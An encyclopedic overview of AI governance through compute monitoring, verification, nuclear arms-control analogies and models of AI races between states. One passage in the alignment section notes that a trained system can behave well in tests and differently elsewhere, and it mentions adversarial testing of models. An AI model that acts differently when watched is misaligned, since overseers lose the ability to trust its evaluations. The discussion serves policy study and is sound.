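# Monitoring, deterrence and the balance of power in the governance of advanced AI

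## What does it mean to say that AI safety depends on control, monitoring and deterrence?

AI governance is the study and practice of the norms, laws and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns everyday products and the harms they cause. A smaller part deals with frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, and the fear that a government or company could use them to dominate everyone else. Some analysts in this part of the field hold that safety depends on three things more than on any single technical fix: who controls the computing power behind AI, who can monitor what its owners do with it, and what deters them from using it against others. They borrow much of their thinking from nuclear arms control. Their critics include researchers who see safety mainly as an engineering problem and scholars who think AI needs no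 special regime at all.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a program works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

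Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from AI chips, processors that specialise in the arithmetic models need. Thousands of them sit together in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

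Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Analysts worry most about reaching it through automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human direction, so that each generation could speed up the development of the next.

Developers have already started doing this. Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that its model Claude was writing almost all of the code for the company's AI safety research, and that recursive self-improvement had begun. Forecast timelines have also shortened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and that a few think it already does.

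In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks such language distorts the debate. Sinha writes that safety worries took over public discussion of AI that month, after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

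### The argument in steps

Writers in this tradition rarely set out their reasoning in full. It comes to something like this:

1. Advanced AI could shift power sharply, between states or within one.
2. How capable an AI system can become depends heavily on compute.
3. Compute is physical, so outsiders can find it, count it and watch it.
4. Rivals will not rely on each other's promises when so much is at stake.
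5. Safety therefore turns on who holds the compute, who can check its use and what deters its misuse.

The claim about power depends mostly on speed. If AI systems take over AI research, a small lead might grow into a very large one before anyone else could respond. The balance of power, a distribution of strength in which no actor can impose its will on all the others, could then fail. Some analysts fear that a state with such a lead could locate an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues, who report both positions, add that even an unjustified fear of losing ground can be dangerous, because it makes states quick to use force. The argument therefore needs only a serious possibility of a sharp shift and governments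 that take it seriously.

Compute matters because it is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and models have grown more capable as developers have used more of it. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months since the early 2010s. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and the estimates Barnett collects put the annual reduction anywhere between threefold and sixtyfold. Even at threefold, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years.

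Compute differs from the other inputs to AI because it is physical. Data, algorithms and trained models are information and can easily be copied, but a chip can serve only one user's calculation at a time, and a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The chips also come from a supply chain with very few firms at some of its steps. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), an essay otherwise fairly pessimistic about regulation, counts this dependence as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to slow AI down. But counting chips doesn't show what the models running on them can do. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI capability can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, so two governments could agree on the number of chips and still disagree about who was ahead.

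The remaining premise concerns trust, because a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind a rival that only pretends to slow down. Barnett concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, whether it keeps to an agreement. Honest states need verification too, since they must convince suspicious rivals that their military sites hide no large stock of chips. Barnett also points out that a government needs largely the same verification system whether it wants to halt AI development, slow it or steer it towards safer methods. Governments that accept less assurance, such as those that rely on lawsuits after the fact, could manage with much less verification.

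Rivalry gives states a reason to check on each other, and such checks might work because compute is physical. If algorithms improved until a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, states would distrust each other as much as before but would have lost their best means of checking.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material, and making either takes large, expensive plants, so states try to control the weapon by controlling the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they find on site, and use seals and cameras to watch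 the material between visits. Enrichment plants get special attention because they largely determine a country's breakout time, the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, a chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and relied on deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. By the late 1960s each could suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, a condition that strategists called mutual assured destruction. A country with good enough missile defences could strike first without fearing retaliation, so the defences looked like a threat. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,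 which limited each of them to two defensive sites, later one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They checked compliance with their own satellites and other surveillance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. Later treaties also provided for inspectors, and for two decades Americans kept watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, but the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction applies the treaty's logic to AI. Under this proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

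The comparison with nuclear weapons fits badly in places. Governments built the bomb, whereas private firms own most AI compute and build most frontier models, so an agreement between states would have to bind companies that answer to shareholders. AI also has far wider civilian use. The data centres that could train a dangerous model also run search engines and translation services for billions of people, so an inspector has to tell dangerous training from ordinary services. Chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder than uranium to detect at a border.

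The most serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Sastry and colleagues observe that knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to get. But published model weights let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive training. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once a model exists, a state may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models rather than count on containing them afterwards.

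AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each of the goods that the main group of nuclear exporting countries controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Even so, the nuclear rules took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

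### Two opposing views

Many AI researchers regard safety as chiefly a problem of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They have a strong case. Training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why it does it, so a system can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous no matter who owned the chips it ran on, and if two rival states each had one, being evenly matched would not make them safer. There are also signs that the problem is tractable. Anthropic tests a model by having another AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving, while a third judges the result. Leike reports that the company's models improved markedly by this measure between May and November 2025, and that simple changes to their training proved very effective. Leike concedes that nobody yet knows how to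 align systems whose actions people can no longer understand, but thinks that researchers can leave that problem to a model, provided they can build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. Another essay from inside the company, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, shares the view that most current models are "pretty well aligned".

However, alignment does not settle whose goals the system serves. Leike admits that making an evil version of Claude, just as smart as the original, "would be pretty easy". A government bent on conquest would want its AI to be perfectly obedient. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) analyses AI competition as a coordination failure, and therefore judges technical alignment "insufficient by itself even if technically successful". But it also finds that restricting compute takes international cooperation too,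 and that AI calls for more coordination than successful arms control ever achieved.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose special rules for AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that harm depends on context that a model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. They would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, secure browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials, which also work against attackers who don't use AI. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that controls on uranium were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because uranium is a bottleneck for nuclear weapons. They see no equivalent for AI, since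 its core techniques are well known and openly available models trail the best closed ones by a few months. A government that tried to control AI in this way would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps limit where researchers may travel, and it would need more restrictions with every advance. The United States once controlled exports of encryption software but later gave up most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

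Narayanan and Kapoor support some rules, such as transparency requirements, and call American export controls on chips a modest step. They also agree with Sastry and colleagues on more of the facts than the talk of bottlenecks suggests. Both expect capabilities to spread as hardware and algorithms improve, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when a capability becomes widely available, and to whom, more than whether it does. They disagree mainly about how much a delay matters. Narayanan and Kapoor see a few months as time to patch systems in hospitals and power grids, and think governments should focus on that work. But if automated AI research can turn a few months' lead into a decisive one, the same delay could determine who holds power afterwards.

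## Why watch computing power, and who holds it?

A government that wants to restrain AI has to control the data, the algorithms, the researchers, the finished models or the chips. The usual case for choosing chips comes from Sastry and colleagues, who in 2024 rated all five on four properties: whether outsiders can detect them, whether their owners can keep others from using them, whether their quantity can be measured, and how few suppliers they come from. Only chips scored high on all four.

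| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can be withheld | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Countable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons behind them are fairly concrete.

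### The four properties

Large clusters are easy to detect because they use so much power. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts (MW) before networking and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023. Someone could put a cluster underground or inside a factory, though as of 2024 nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer.

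Compute is also easy to withhold. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and a company that rents out chips over a network can close a customer's account. Even if a hacker breaks in, the owner can cut off access after noticing. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm in this way. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.

Chips can be counted, and they have known specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of the links between them. Research talent has no comparable unit, and civil liberties rightly limit how a government may control it.

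Sastry and colleagues think regulators would fail to control the most dangerous models if they waited until someone used one harmfully, as they do with most products. A finished model runs on so few chips that nobody could reliably find every copy, and a virus designed by a model does its damage far from the computer the model runs on.

### From lithography machines to data centres

The supply chain for AI chips has the fewest companies near its start. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. One machine weighs about 165 tons, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

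The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC packages each chip with high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The supply of this memory was perhaps the main limit on production in late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

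By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped, and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all have TSMC manufacture the chips they design, so anyone who wanted to count new AI chips could start with TSMC's shipping records.

A second supply chain would weaken this concentration, and China is building one. Huawei has had its own since American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and suggests that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. The concentration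 therefore looks likely to last for a few years, although a small share of a very large total can still be a lot of chips.

### Who holds the compute?

Epoch AI estimates, largely from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese share uncertain.

Ownership is just as concentrated among companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

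The companies that build the best-known models often own very little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mainly from these same giants. Analysts therefore track use separately from ownership, and they measure both in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of a single H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

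| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. Renting helps a regulator because the cloud company can see which customers use a lot of compute and can cut them off. But it also means that a register of owners would not show who is training what. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, these five developers probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements and answer search queries, so a huge data centre is weak evidence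 of a frontier model.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the combined computing power of about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

The largest single sites have grown even faster, with the record for computing capacity doubling every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder is Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates its computing capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, its capital cost at $47 billion and its power at 1,246 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

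That figure for Colossus 2 is only days old. Until 27 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, ranked first with 1,037 MW. Epoch AI then raised its Colossus 2 estimate by almost a third. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is consistent with a revision of this size. Outsiders can evidently find the largest data centers and roughly measure their power, but an agreement that allowed each side a precise amount of compute would need more accurate estimates.

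Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power. It gets less than half as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2. Less efficient chips are a handicap for China, but they also make a site with a given amount of computing power easier to spot.

### How many chips does a large training run need?

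The largest training run known to Epoch AI took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Suppose another developer wants to complete a run of the same size in 100 days, using chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.
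2. In that time one chip performs 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^21, operations.
3. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by 3.5 × 10^21 gives about 145,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kW each, slightly more than an H100's share of its server, they draw about 200 MW.

This run would be difficult to hide, though Colossus 2 could finish it openly in about ten days. China could do it too. Despite the narrow supply chain, it has assembled about 189,000 H100-equivalents, mostly in Huawei chips, at two sites in Inner Mongolia, Horinger and Ulanqab.

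This table shows how many chips would reach the same capability in later years, if algorithms improved at four different rates:

| Years later | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72,000 | 48,000 | 14,500 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 16,000 | 1,450 | 58 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 5,400 | 145 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,500 | 600 | 1 or 2 | under 1 |

The traditional assumption is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 3-fold a year. This comes from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024 on 231 language models. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises it, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. That work covered only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

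Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from February 2026, gives a more recent estimate of 10×. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. The outer columns of the table show the ends of its 80% range, 2× and 50×. At 10×, a run that fills a 200 MW data centre today would fit into nineteen ordinary servers after three years. The table also leaves out hardware improvements, and the performance of a single chip grows about 1.6× a year.

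The post itself calls the evidence for the 10× figure "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish their training compute, and they can tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare them. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and fit a line through them. With so few points, the slope is very uncertain, and it has occasionally implied gains of 30,000× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a version of this method and got between 16× and 60× a year, depending on how it combined the lines. It forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

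Suppose inspectors can reliably find any cluster of 1,000 chips or more. A capability that takes 145,000 chips at first would remain detectable for about four and a half years if the number of chips it needs falls 3× a year, a little over two years at 10×, and fifteen months at 50×.

Small clusters may gain less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new training methods at different scales. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That change helps mostly in large training runs. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, compared with the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. If this holds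 at larger scales, the numbers in the table would fall more and more slowly as the clusters shrank. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models rest on extending the curves by another five orders of magnitude.

The pattern might also change if compute became scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers facing a lasting limit on compute might find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. A treaty that capped training runs could therefore encourage research that would undermine it.

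Better algorithms therefore shorten the time during which compute monitoring can detect the development of a given capability. They would defeat monitoring entirely only if a handful of chips could produce something catastrophic. The newest models stay visible because developers use most of the efficiency gains to build more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

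### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute to decide which models deserve special attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The frontier AI laws of California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the European threshold in 100 days would take about 2,900 of the chips in the example, and reaching the American one would take about 29,000.

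A threshold of this kind has a practical advantage over a test of what the model can do, because the developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. But a fixed number becomes outdated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 has since been trained with five times that much, and as budgets grow the threshold will cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable.

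A fixed compute threshold will also miss more of the models it was meant to catch as algorithms improve. Barnett argues that regulators must lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models below it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two to keep catching models of the same capability. A developer can reach 10^24 with about 290 chips running for 100 days, so the rule would start to cover many small companies and universities.

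Specialised models already have this problem. Compute was never much of a barrier for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate limit for them of 10^23 operations, about what 29 chips can perform in 100 days, and one existing model appeared to exceed it.

### Running models instead of training them

A threshold on training compute is a less reliable guide to a model's capability than it was, because less of that capability now comes from training. Since about 2024, developers have also improved their models' answers by letting them compute for longer on each question. OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and inference in 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier found that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could keep every run below 10^26 FLOP and still use an enormous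 amount of compute.

This is a serious flaw in training thresholds, but it matters much less for monitoring chips. One copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips, but a hundred thousand copies doing AI research would need a very large data centre, and inspectors could look for that just as they look for training. Deciding what to count is harder. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to mid-2026, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so an agreement that limited only operations per second would have missed much of that growth.

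### Training spread over distant sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. If each site can work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results, slower connections are enough, and one training run can span several cities.

If the 200 MW run in the example were split between three sites, each would use less than 100 MW, and Epoch AI finds data centres below that size harder to locate. If it were split between a hundred sites, each would need only 1,450 chips and 2 MW. Biden's order would not have counted such a network as a cluster, because it counted only chips in a single data centre. The training run would still have been large enough to report.

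Developers have an innocent reason to move in this direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends continued, and no single site has that many yet.

Distributing a training run across many small sites makes it much harder to detect by looking for large buildings. It has much less effect on methods that track chips, because the run still needs 145,000 of them and they still come from the same few factories. A verifier with good sales records could notice that a hundred small sites had each bought 1,450 chips. Without such records, a patient cheater could probably avoid detection. The run would also take longer if the links between sites were too slow, and in a race that delay might be enough to deter cheating.

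### Open-weight models and distillation

Anyone with a model's published weights can retrain it with far less compute than the original training run took, and some people will do so to remove its safeguards. Compute monitoring does not work against an individual who wants one copy of a model that is already public. It can still help limit wide use, since serving thousands of people takes thousands of chips. It can also warn a government of the next model, which has to be trained before anyone can publish it. The law, not monitoring, determines whether the government can then stop the developer from publishing.

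Distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability without its weights. A developer trains a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The same ratio would reduce the 145,000 chips in the example to about 4,300. There is little reason to expect exactly this ratio for frontier models, but even a much smaller saving would help a country short of chips.

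Distillation has become a dispute between governments. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had called distillation a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, because developers everywhere use it and it is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers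 described it as one factor among several.

If the American official is right, a lead in chips gives the leader less time than one would expect from the hardware figures, because a follower can train its model partly on the answers of the leader's model. The remedy lies mostly outside compute governance. Distillation takes millions of answers, so companies that sell access to their models can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a register of chips would not help find them. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, however. To go beyond the best existing model, a developer still needs a great deal of compute of its own, and monitors can watch for that.

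## Why would states race, and would an even balance of power make the race safer?

A state that buys AI chips to avoid falling behind gives its rivals a reason to buy more. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond. Two governments that only want to be left alone could still end up in an arms race, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

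AI makes the dilemma worse. A rival's AI capability is hard to measure, so a cautious government will assume that the rival is stronger than it looks. Intentions are also hard to judge, because a data centre used to design medicines looks much like one used to design cyberweapons. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems, so both sides might expect to win.

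A lead in AI might also compound. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace, and a government that expects this has little reason to wait.

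Analysts disagree about whether a fast race is worse than a slow one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies mainly in a long, murky period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. A quicker and more open race might leave less room for miscalculation. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, replies in the same volume that speed itself makes companies and governments cut corners, and that companies are already doing so. Both could be right, but a race is unlikely to stay open if each side thinks that everything is at stake.

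### The case for an American lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they also set out the case for it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that a state with sole control of it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On this view, AI systems could do most of the work in an economy and speed up science, and the resulting economic and technical superiority would become military superiority.

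Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of such power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck its rivals' infrastructure with a cyberweapon or overwhelm them with drones, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also disable those weapons, and could then decide whether its rivals survived.

If somebody is going to hold this power, it matters a great deal who does. Advocates fear that an authoritarian state would use it to abolish free elections and make its own rule permanent, and they think a democracy is much less likely to do so. They also expect some rival to race whatever the United States does, so they argue that American restraint would leave the world no safer and let someone worse gain the power.

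States also have reason to race because the sooner AGI arrives, the sooner it can cure diseases and raise living standards. Racing may help with safety too, because researchers learn more from the most capable models than from weak ones, and can use those models for alignment research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it by spending extra months on safety while its rival was still behind. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival would not have those extra months.

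Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the numbers in the table matters. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. If the table is right, one-sided restraint is reckless.

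### Would the winner really dominate?

James Fearon doubts that AI could give one state a strategic monopoly. As the editors of the volume with Kreps and Brundage summarise his argument, a state could never rely on AI to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to shoot down every missile, because it could not rehearse such an attack in the real world. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make biological weapons.

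Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, and they answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their answer is fair, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is likely. Fearon's argument seems strongest for the first years after AGI, when a state would still have to build any new sensors and interceptors in factories. The argument also largely does not address subnuclear dominance. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but a government might hesitate to use them against a rival that crippled its banks or outproduced it tenfold.

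Another objection is that espionage would make any lead short. A spy who copies a model's weights saves the cost of training it, and rivals who already know that a method works can often reproduce it. But China has fewer chips, so it could run only about a seventh as many copies of a stolen model as the United States could. A stolen copy would also become outdated quickly if the developer were using the original to design its successor. Espionage therefore shortens a lead most when progress is gradual, and least when AI speeds up its own development, which is the case that advocates of racing care about.

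### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote down a simple mathematical model of developers who trade safety for speed. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
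4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success and an expected payoff of almost 0.4. If B lets A win, its expected payoff is half of 0.7, or 0.35, so B chooses the lower safety level and overtakes A.

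Now suppose that A lowers its safety to 0.6. To overtake, B would have to lower its own safety to just below 0.3. Letting A win is also worth 0.3 to B, so B has nothing to gain. A can therefore stop at 0.6 and win the race, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. If the gap were only 0.1, safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. Two equal teams would take no precautions. In the model, an even balance is the most dangerous position if both sides know about it, and a large lead is the safest, much as Aschenbrenner supposed. But each team's capability is fixed in the model. If a state speeds up to widen its lead, its rival may speed up too, leaving the gap unchanged.

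Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when the teams know less. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
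| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, because a team that cannot tell where it stands gains too little from cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both teams know both capabilities, any close race is dangerous, however capable the teams are. The fourth row is an exception, because when enmity is moderate and capability counts for less, it is safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

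Taken literally, the model implies that inspectors who count each side's chips might start the race they hoped to prevent, by revealing that the two sides are almost even. However, the teams in the model choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements or react to each other. The model therefore leaves out another use of inspections, which is to report whether a rival has slowed down.

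### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the older model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, the leading state wins with a probability that depends on a number, m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and almost always if m is 20.

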